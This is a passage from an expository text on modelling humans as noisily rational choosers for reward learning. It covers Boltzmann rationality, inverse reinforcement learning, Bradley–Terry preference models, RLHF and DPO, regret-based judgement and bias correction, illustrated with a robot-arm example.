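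Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two options. Write ψ(d) for the odds of choosing an option over one that is worth d less. Now take three options, where A is worth d₁ more than B, and B is worth d₂ more than C. The odds of A against C are the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C, so

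ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

Adding differences in value therefore multiplies the odds. If better options are always more likely, only an exponential function has this property, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. With β = 1, a push worth 2 more than the alternative has odds of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, which gives the probability of 0.88 from the arm example.

The argument holds only for three or more options, because with two, any rule based on the difference in value passes the test. It also doesn't show that people obey the axiom. Luce wanted to describe human choice, whereas Pitis uses the axiom to say how an artificial agent should choose.

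#### Maximum entropy

Jeon and colleagues start from a weaker assumption about the user, namely that their choices fall short of the best possible reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out one, because any other would build in further assumptions about the user. The problem is then to

maximise −Σ p(c) ln p(c), subject to Σ p(c) r(c) = r_max − ε and Σ p(c) = 1

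where p(c) is the probability of choice c, r(c) is its reward and r_max is the highest reward available. The standard method gives each constraint a multiplier, here β for the first and λ for the second, and sets the derivative with respect to p(c) to zero:

−ln p(c) − 1 + β r(c) + λ = 0

Solving for p(c) gives p(c) ∝ exp(β r(c)), which is the noisily rational rule. This also gives β a concrete meaning, since each value of β corresponds to one value of ε. For the arm, where a wrong push loses 2, the correspondence is as follows:

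| β | Probability of the better push | Average loss per push (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.005 |

Jeon and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they go on to equate the rule with satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to maximising, because people behave differently once they have reached an acceptable level. Someone who is happy with any mug within 12 steps has no reason to prefer one at 10 steps to one at 12, but under the noisily rational rule they are more likely to choose the nearer mug at every positive β. The derivation constrains only the average reward over many choices, so it sets no threshold for a single choice.

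### Learning a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually from demonstrations. Early methods assumed that the demonstrations were optimal. Under that assumption, if the user carries the coffee gently, the system rules out every value of w below 2. A user who was just slow that day would mislead it permanently. The noisily rational rule replaces this hard limit with probabilities, and researchers have used it in two main ways.

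Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward function. Suppose the only candidates are w = 1 and w = 3, each with a prior of 0.5. If w is 1, the quick route's reward is 3 higher, and with β = 1 the user takes the gentle route with probability 0.05. If w is 3, the gentle route's reward is 3 higher, and the user takes it with probability 0.95. After seeing one gentle trip, the system gives w = 3 a probability of 0.95. The calculation is the same as for the mug and the glass, except that the hypotheses are now reward functions.

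Maximum-entropy IRL, from Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, instead looks for the single reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose the user carries the mug four times, three times gently and once quickly. The gentle route is worth 3w − 6 more than the quick one, so with β = 1 its odds are exp(3w − 6). The observed odds are 3 to 1, which gives w ≈ 2.37. At this value the model predicts an average of 1.75 drops per trip, which matches the user's average. If it predicted more drops than the user spilled, a higher w would make the demonstrations more probable, and if it predicted fewer, a lower w would. The averages also match for any number of features, such as steps, drops and distance from a person, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of them.

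These sums are easy with only two routes, but a real arm has endless possible trajectories, and the formula divides by a sum over all of them. Jeon and colleagues list several ways around this, including approximating the sum near the demonstration and estimating it from a sample of trajectories. When actions have uncertain results, as on a slippery floor, nobody can choose an exact path in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time.

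### Other behaviour as a choice

People also reveal what they want when they push a robot aside, tell it something or switch it off. The framework of Jeon and colleagues, reward-rational implicit choice, covers all of these with the noisily rational rule. It needs the set of options C that the person could have chosen from and a grounding ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or the press of a button. The likelihood of choice c under reward function r is then

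P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

Suppose the arm is bringing the mug to the user along a path that passes over their laptop, and the user presses the off switch. Here C contains two options. Pressing the switch translates into the arm staying where it is, and doing nothing translates into the arm following the planned path.

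Suppose delivering the mug is worth 8 and each of the six remaining steps subtracts 1, so carrying on is worth 2. If the user minds the arm crossing their laptop, carrying on is worth 4 less, or −2. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases. With β = 1, a user who minds presses the switch with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't mind presses it with probability 0.12. If the robot starts with equal priors and the user presses the switch, it should then be 88% sure that the user minds, and it can plan a route around the laptop next time. If it had treated the press only as a command, it would have stopped without learning anything about what the user minds.

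Doing nothing would also have been evidence. If the user lets the arm carry on, there is an 88% chance, using the same numbers, that they don't mind, though this inference would be wrong if they had left the room and couldn't reach the switch.

The same recipe covers less obvious cases:

| Behaviour | Options the person had | What an option translates into |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the arm aside | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
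| Giving an instruction | Every instruction in the robot's domain | Any path that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Praising or punishing the robot | Praise or punishment | For praise, the path the robot took; for punishment, the path the person expected |
| Leaving a room in a certain state | Every state it could have been in | Past behaviour that would have led to that state |

A robot can learn much about what a person wants from the options they passed over. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. If a room has a spotless carpet beside a paved path, the people who live there have probably been avoiding the carpet, and the robot should too.

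A system can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, if each piece is independent of the others once the reward function is known. Each kind can have its own β, and the designer's choice of these values matters because a person may be careful when answering a question but clumsy with a joystick.

### What β does to an inference

In the arm example, each left push multiplies the odds of the mug by exp(2β). With β = 1 the factor is 7.4, so two left pushes brought the mug's probability to 0.98 earlier. With β = 0.25 the factor is only 1.6, and the same two pushes bring it to 0.73.

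Now suppose the user's true β is 0.25. They push the wrong way 38% of the time, so about one time in seven their first two pushes both go the wrong way. After two wrong pushes, a system that assumes β = 1 assigns a 98% probability to the wrong object and will probably start moving towards it. A system with the right β assigns that object only 73%, and a cautious assistant would wait for more input.

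The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. If a designer makes every reward four times as large and divides β by four, all the probabilities stay the same. As Pitis notes, a designer can therefore infer only the product of β and the reward scale from a user's choices. Even so, Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback.

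### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

A designer can estimate β by giving the user a known reward function and measuring how well they follow it. Suppose the designer asks the user to fetch the mug, and nine of the user's ten pushes go left, the correct direction. The odds of a correct push are then 9 to 1, and setting exp(2β) = 9 gives β ≈ 1.1. The designer can then use that value when the user's goal is unknown.

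Ghosal and colleagues tested this approach on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. Simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a path, comparing two paths, or choosing when to stop a robot. For each kind of feedback, the researchers estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback on four known reward functions. They then used this estimate to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces, and compared the result with those obtained using a default of β = 1 and the true β.

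When the simulated people were very noisy, the estimated β worked much better than the default and about as well as the true value. Assuming too high a β made the robot perform worse, while assuming too low a β did little harm.

If a person never makes a mistake, their true reward function is among the best explanations of their choices at any β, so assuming a low β only makes the system less certain. But if they choose something worth d less than the best option, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−βd). For a wrong push, where d is 2, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 3. The higher the assumed β, the more strongly a single mistake counts as evidence against the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available. However, a low guess made the inferred reward values less accurate,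 even though the robot's behaviour hardly suffered.

β also affects what a system should ask for. Because a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, it might seem always to be more informative than a comparison between two. In an earlier simulation by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best feedback at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the order depends on the person. With a high β, demonstrations gave more information, but with a low β, comparisons did, even though both had the same β. A very noisy demonstrator mostly wanders among paths that reveal little about the reward. A well-chosen comparison removes those paths and leaves two that differ in a way that matters.

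Seven people then tried the task, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. To make demonstrations hard, the researchers ran the game at six steps per second and had the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing. Estimating β significantly improved what the system learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

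This is encouraging, but the sample was tiny, and the participants were following reward functions that the researchers showed them on screen. People may behave differently when pursuing their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues call estimating β without a known reward function an open problem. A system can in principle infer β and the reward function together, but it then has to distinguish unusual preferences from mistakes.

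### When people err in the same direction

People also make systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out over many choices the way random ones tend to. The noisily rational rule never gives a worse option a higher probability than the best one. If most people predictably choose the worse of two options, the rule fits best at β = 0, where it gives each option a probability of one half. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution addresses part of this problem by allowing a person's errors to persist from one action to the next.

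Choices under risk are a well-known example. Offered either $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a model of such choices from behavioural economics, cumulative prospect theory. The model keeps the exponential rule but applies it to distorted versions of the rewards and probabilities, meant to capture how people perceive them.

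For rewards, the model uses

v(R) = R^a for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^b for losses

With a and b below 1, the difference between $100 and $130 feels smaller than the difference between $0 and $30. With λ above 1, losses weigh more than gains. For probabilities, the model uses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and a similar curve for losses. With typical settings, people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. Even the first distortion can explain the choice of the $100. If a is 0.5, the certain option feels worth 10 and the gamble 0.8 × 11.4, or about 9.1.

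#### The traffic light and the cups

Kwon and colleagues first asked 30 people online to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about that chance and whether they had to decide within eight seconds.

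Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating had the higher expected reward. The two models fitted equally well at 95%, where stopping was the best choice, but the risk-aware model fitted significantly better at 5%. In that model, drivers stop because they overestimate both the chance of a red light and its cost. When one option was much better than the other, people picked the better one 93% of the time, so the risk-aware model seems to matter most when the options are close in expected reward.

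In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey chose the stable tower, and again only the risk-aware model matched this. This is weaker evidence for the risk-aware model than it seems, because the researchers scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to, and the risk-aware model has more parameters.

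A laboratory study with ten people provides better evidence, since it tested whether the model made the robot more useful. After ten practice rounds, each participant built one tower with each version of the robot. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also felt the work was more efficient, although their preference for that robot fell just short of statistical significance.

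The model requires the rewards and probabilities the person faces as inputs. A robot can learn these from experience with cups but may not have them in a new situation. The user studies also covered only single decisions.

These choices may not be errors. Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal because it earns one point less on average. But a person who dislikes seeing a tower collapse is choosing well by their own standards, and the points are the wrong reward function for them. Both interpretations predict that the person will choose the stable tower, but an assistant that took the choice for a mistake might steer them towards the unstable one, while an assistant that took it for a preference would help build the stable one.

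### Near-duplicate options

Luce's axiom also causes trouble when some options are almost the same. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The exponential rule gives each reply the same probability, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the distinct reply gets about 9%.

This problem is especially severe for robot trajectories, because a small change to any path produces another path. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and the mug, and a planner lists nine nearly identical paths to the left of the vase and one to the right, all equally good. The rule predicts that an indifferent user will go left 90% of the time. If the user then goes right, the system may conclude that they dislike the left side, even though the 90% prediction came only from how many paths the planner listed on each side.

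Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for this in *LESS is More*, where LESS stands for "limiting errors due to similar selections". The method measures how similar trajectories are in the features that matter to the user, then divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories on the list. If the nine left-hand paths count as identical, each keeps one ninth of its weight. Left and right then each have a probability of 0.5, and an indifferent user who goes right no longer looks unusual.

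An older remedy from economics, the nested logit model, puts similar options into groups. The person first chooses a group and then an option within it, so near-duplicates take probability mainly from one another. Nested logit needs someone to define the groups and LESS needs a measure of similarity, so with either method the designer must decide which differences between options a user would care about. To test whether a correction is needed, Pitis suggests adding or removing other options and checking whether the odds of choosing one fixed option over another change.

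### Users who are still learning what they like

In the models so far, the user knows their own reward function, even if they act on it imperfectly. But someone new to a film service may not yet know what they like. They might try several genres before finding that they like thrillers best, and their early choices would mislead a system that treated them as settled preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, studies what an observer can learn from such a person.

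How much an observer can infer from a user's choices depends on how the user learns. A "no-regret" learner's average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can find this user's favourite by copying their latest choice, but may never learn how much they like anything else. For example, a user who picks thrillers from the start and never tries another genre may enjoy only thrillers or may enjoy every genre equally, and no algorithm can tell from their choices which is true.

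The other possibility is a user who chooses by the noisily rational rule, using estimates of their own enjoyment that improve over time. This person keeps watching some films they like less, and the proportions show how strong their preferences are:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(p(a) / p(b))

Suppose the user settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 more to them than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than horror films. The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate, provided the user's own estimates improve quickly enough. The user's early experiments still count, but they become a smaller share of the record.

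Some inconsistency can therefore be useful, because a user who always picks their favourite never shows how they would trade off the alternatives. But this result depends on the strong assumptions that the observer knows β and that the user continues to choose every option occasionally. The paper also concedes that a perfectly noisily rational person would need an exact estimate of every option's value, which few people could have. It reports no experiments with people.

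### How much one number can cover

Lindner and El-Assady argue that refining a general rule will not be enough, because no universal model describes how people give feedback. An expert may demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice may only be able to judge someone else's attempt. A doctor may evaluate a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, lose motivation and get tired during an interaction. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers favour simple models because these make learning tractable. Their position paper offers 18 research questions but no data or replacement model.

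Estimating β separately for each person and each kind of feedback partly meets this demand. A novice can have a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons. However, a β estimated once does not change when the user gets tired, and it still represents errors as random even if they are systematic.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much that matters by giving their simulated people consistent biases. Some gave too little weight to later rewards, and others focused on the most intense moments of an experience. For demonstrations, an estimated β led to better inferences than the default under each bias. In one test where the simulated people had both biases, the robot using the default β missed 37% of the improvement it could have made over acting at random, compared with 11% using the estimated β and 5% using a method that knew the exact biases.

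The estimated β helps, even though it doesn't describe these biases, because a lower value makes the system draw weaker conclusions from behaviour that the model can't explain. For short-sighted demonstrators, simply lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 closed most of the gap, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

Estimating β did not help, however, when the simulated people were optimistic, meaning that they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting value changed from one reward function to another, so a value estimated on the calibration tasks didn't carry over to the real task. When the bias was strong, all the candidate reward functions fit the behaviour about equally badly, and no choice of β could have singled out the right one.

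## The user as a judge comparing two options

People can compare two attempts at a task they couldn't demonstrate themselves, because they only have to recognise the better one. In the coloured-tile game of Ghosal and colleagues, the marker was hard to steer, but the seven players who steered it answered comparisons almost perfectly. Someone who has never held a joystick can watch two clips of a robot arm and pick the better one, and someone who couldn't summarise a lease can often tell which of two summaries is clearer.

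Comparing can also be easier than scoring. A person who rates clips out of ten needs a stable idea of what a seven means. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), such scales can vary substantially between people, and even for one person on different days, despite careful training. A comparison needs no scale and, per the guide, generally has a lower measurement error than a rating.

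Comparisons are also easy to collect in large numbers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a common routine in which a user types a query, the system generates two answers, and the user picks one. Chatbot users can therefore supply training data during ordinary conversations.

A rating such as a thumbs-up can be cheaper and easier to give than a comparison, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out, and someone looking for the best items on a list gains little from comparing the two worst. Comparisons are much better for ordering the top few. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) recommends collecting both, and treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. It identifies a realistic setting in which a mixture gives more accurate scores than either kind alone for the same budget.

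### The Bradley–Terry formula

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that links such choices to scores. If r(A) is the score of option A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisily rational rule with two options and β = 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives another common version:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

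The probability that the user picks an option depends only on the difference between the two scores. The user picks an option that scores 1 higher with probability 0.73, and one that scores 2 higher with probability 0.88, the same as for a correct push in the arm example.

Odds multiply here too, so if people prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, the formula predicts that they prefer A to C by six to one. People's choices can break this pattern or even be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), so some researchers use preference models without scores.

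### How comparisons train a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers fit it to human comparisons by minimising the cross-entropy between people's choices and the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula computes from the scores.

For each comparison, training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. When the chosen answer already leads by 2, that probability is 0.12 and the correction is small. When it trails by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the correction is about seven times as large.

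Once the reward model is ready, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, call it a de facto standard and set out the formula behind it. The score of an answer is

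score = k × ln(new probability / original probability) + a term for the prompt

where the two probabilities are those that the language model gives to the answer after and before training, and k is a constant. The term for the prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With k = 1, the chosen answer leads by ln 4, or about 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a probability of 0.8. DPO adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. It changes the training procedure but keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

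Both methods learn only how answers to the same prompt compare. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. If both answers to a medical question are wrong and the annotator picks the less dangerous one, the record looks the same as a choice between two good answers.

### What the score adds up

For a clip of a robot, researchers have usually taken the score to be the partial return, which is the sum of rewards during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips by their regret instead, meaning how much the behaviour loses compared with acting optimally from the same start. When actions have certain results,

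regret = value of the start − (partial return + value of the end)

where the value of a position is the best return the user can still get from there.

Suppose the user wants the glass, 10 steps to the right of the gripper, and watches two clips. In one, the arm takes two steps towards the glass, and in the other it takes two steps away:

| Clip | Partial return | Value of the start | Value of the end | Regret |
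|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the glass | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −10 | −12 | 4 |

Under the partial-return model, the two clips have equal returns, so the user chooses each with probability 0.5. The regret model uses the negative of the regret in the same formula, so the user prefers the clip showing movement towards the glass with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98. Most people would presumably prefer that clip, as the regret model predicts.

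The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In one example from Knox and colleagues, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape loses some reward and the speeding car has lost none so far. But the first clip also has much higher regret, because a crash is now imminent.

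A lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, although buying it was a bad decision. To remove the effect of luck, the full regret model takes the value of the best action minus the value of the one taken, and adds up these differences across all the actions. Both values are averages over possible outcomes. The model assumes that people judge the decision rather than the outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or how a question is asked can influence which they do.

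#### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people's judgements of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 map. The van gained $50 if it reached its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and either event ended the trip. An ordinary road square cost $1 and a brick one cost $2. A roadblock cost another $1, and a coin gave $1 back.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They taught the participants these amounts and had them drive the van. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers and all data from anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

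They then scored each model on held-out preferences, after fitting one number per model, the overall scale of the rewards:

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model improved on guessing by 0.12 and the partial-return model by 0.07, but neither predicted individual answers very well. The regret model's cross-entropy of 0.57 means that it typically gave a probability of about 57% to the person's actual answer, compared with 54% for partial return. The "same" answers explain part of this weak performance, because no model can get below 0.69 on them under this scoring.

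A separate analysis supports the idea behind regret. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

The researchers also learned reward functions from the preferences and checked how well a van would drive with them. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. The researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help the partial return model, which made the comparison generous to it. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

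These results come from one simple map. Participants also judged the van by amounts of money that the researchers had taught them, so the study gives better evidence of how people assess progress towards a known goal than of how they judge by their own standards. The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour. The researchers deliberately made that hard on this map, and the model still performed better.

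#### When partial return leaves the best policy open

Knox and colleagues also proved that partial return can leave the best policy undetermined, even with unlimited comparisons. In their simplest case, applied to the arm, the true reward is −1 per step until the gripper holds the glass, and another reward function gives +1 per step. Every two-step clip is worth 4 more under the second function, so the differences between clips are the same and both functions predict the same preferences. But under the second function, the arm does best by never reaching the glass.

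Designers often avoid this problem by making every attempt last the same number of steps. The regret model doesn't need this workaround, because changing the reward to +1 also changes which steps are optimal. With that reward, the model would predict that people prefer steps away from the glass, and their answers would rule out the +1 reward.

In another case, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. On average, the risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, a judge who compares outcomes by partial return and never makes a mistake prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so these answers can't show whether to take the risk. If the judge's choices were noisy, how often they picked each option would show how large the prize was, just as a film viewer's inconsistent choices revealed the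 strength of their preferences.

The proofs also cover clips only one step long, which matters for chatbots because developers usually treat a whole answer as one step. Comparisons of such clips give no information about the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a user types "fix this" and can choose between a guess at the bug and a question about what is wrong. The question does nothing useful by itself, so whether it is better depends on how much the rest of the conversation matters. If the conversation always ended with the answer, partial return and regret would predict the same choice, since both answers start from the same prompt.

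Under the regret model, comparisons determine the best policy. Optimal clips have a regret of 0 and all others have more, so the clips that judges rank highest contain exactly the optimal actions. The proof assumes that judges follow the regret model and that they compare every possible pair of clips.

### What the judge expects to happen next

Partial return is still common. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing which clips to show people, adds up the rewards in each clip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), however, avoids partial return when simulating human judges, citing the findings of Knox and colleagues.

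Using the wrong model can be harmless. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that if people judge by regret and a designer fits partial return, the learned "reward" approximates how good each action is compared with the best one. For the user who wants the glass, a step towards it would get 0 and a step away −2. An arm that maximises these numbers still goes to the glass. But if someone moves the glass to the other side of the table, the numbers still favour steps towards its old position. The original reward, −1 per step until the gripper holds the glass, would still work.

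People may instead judge a clip by what it earned plus what they expect to follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model of this kind, which adds the value of the end position to the partial return. If two clips start from the same place and actions are deterministic, this model makes the same prediction as the regret model. If the clips start from different places, the two models can disagree. Suppose one clip shows a badly steered arm that starts 3 steps from the glass and ends 5 steps away, while the other shows a well-steered arm that starts 10 steps away and ends 8 steps away. A judge who counts the value of the end position prefers the first clip with probability 0.95, while a judge who goes by regret prefers the second with probability 0.98.

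All these models assume that the judge knows a lot. To calculate regret, a person would have to know the best possible continuation from every position. *SP3O* (2026) considers this too much to assume and proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which judges can learn what they need from the clips themselves. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people do look ahead when they judge text. When they see half of a solution to a maths problem, they imagine how it will continue and compare it with the best alternative.

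How people imagine a clip continuing depends on how capable they think the system is. Suppose two people with the same goal compare two clips of a robot arm that start in the same place and earn the same reward. The first clip ends 4 steps from the glass, with a narrow gap between two vases still to cross, and the second ends 7 steps away with a clear path. The person who trusts the arm expects it to need 4 more steps after the first clip and 7 after the second, and prefers the first with probability 0.95. The person who thinks the arm will get stuck at the gap and waste 6 steps expects 10 and 7, and prefers the first with probability 0.05.

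*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affected their preferences. A reward model that doesn't account for these beliefs could treat a person's doubt that a robot can follow a route as dislike of the route.

### Changing β for each comparison

People also make predictable mistakes when they compare answers. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people picked the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

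If annotators share such a bias, a single β for all their comparisons can't correct it. Suppose three out of four annotators choose the biased answer to a question. With β = 1, the best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. Halving β doubles the lead, because the scores must still reproduce the three-to-one split. At any positive β, the biased answer has the higher score, and a language model trained to maximise the score will learn to give it.

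Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore give each comparison its own β. A language model first estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β is one half and k controls how steeply β falls around it. A choice that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, while one that looks biased gets a β near 0 and hardly affects the scores. With a three-to-one split, the correct answer ends up with the higher score if the β for the unbiased choices is more than three times the β for the biased ones.

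The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the person chose. If someone avoids the trap in the Linda problem, their choice keeps its full weight. A method based only on the difficulty of the question would discard these valuable answers too.

Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. Simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the adjusted β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 2% after training with a fixed β. When the simulated annotators chose the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with the adjusted β scored 53.5%.

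The method works only as well as its bias detector. For the 21 biases that the detector recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases it recognised at a rate close to chance, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the detector was consistently wrong, so the method needed some information about the right answers.

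Unlike the Linda problem, many questions of preference have no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which of a person's choices to discount, but they defend the practice for biases that decades of psychological experiments have documented. This defence is weaker for risk aversion, which may be a real preference rather than a mistake.

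### Judges with different purposes

A reward model usually combines comparisons from many people, who may want different things. Suppose 60% of the people who type "fix this" want corrected code and 40% want an explanation, and each person picks the answer they want 95% of the time. The corrected code then wins 59% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05), so its score is only 0.36 higher than the explanation's.

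The pooled data look like the choices of one very noisy judge with a β of about 0.12, but no one in this group has such a weak preference. Each person chose quite consistently, and their preferred answer leads by about 3. A chatbot trained to maximise the pooled score would give everybody corrected code.

With more than two answers, pooling people's preferences can rank one answer above another that most people prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over people's hidden purposes amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of people like bare code best, then code with comments, then an explanation. The other 40% like code with comments best, then an explanation, then bare code. Bare code beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. Code with comments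 beats bare code 40% of the time and the explanation every time, for a total of 1.4, so it wins. That may be a sensible compromise, but if the explanation weren't an option, bare code would win 60% to 40%.

Pooling can also favour some people's views over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven openly available reward models' scores on questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models, all from 2023, differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order of closeness (average rank correlation 0.67). Adding instructions to the prompt did not remove the models' social biases.

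#### When the purpose also shapes the question

Giving the reward model each person's purpose helps only if the data include people with different purposes comparing answers to similar questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and also prefer technical answers. From the experts' comparisons alone, a system can't determine whether technical answers suit those topics or those people.

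They tested this with a public dataset in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups had also written different kinds of prompts, so the researchers used a version with simulated labels for the missing combinations. They trained three reward models that received the annotator's purpose as an input. When purpose and prompt type always matched in the training data, all three models did well on new matching examples. On mismatched examples, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set judged for helpfulness, their accuracy fell below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

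Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples. Giving the model a separate output for each purpose also helped, as did discouraging it from using the type of prompt as a clue. But the researchers knew each annotator's purpose, which developers usually don't know when they collect comparisons from ordinary conversations.

#### Adding inferred intent to the score

Wang and colleagues try to work out the purpose from the prompt. Their method, adaptive intent-driven preference optimisation (A-IPO), breaks the prompt into smaller questions, looks up relevant facts and predicts the user's intentions. It then adds a bonus to the score of each answer according to how well the answer matches them:

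new score = old score + λ × similarity to the intent

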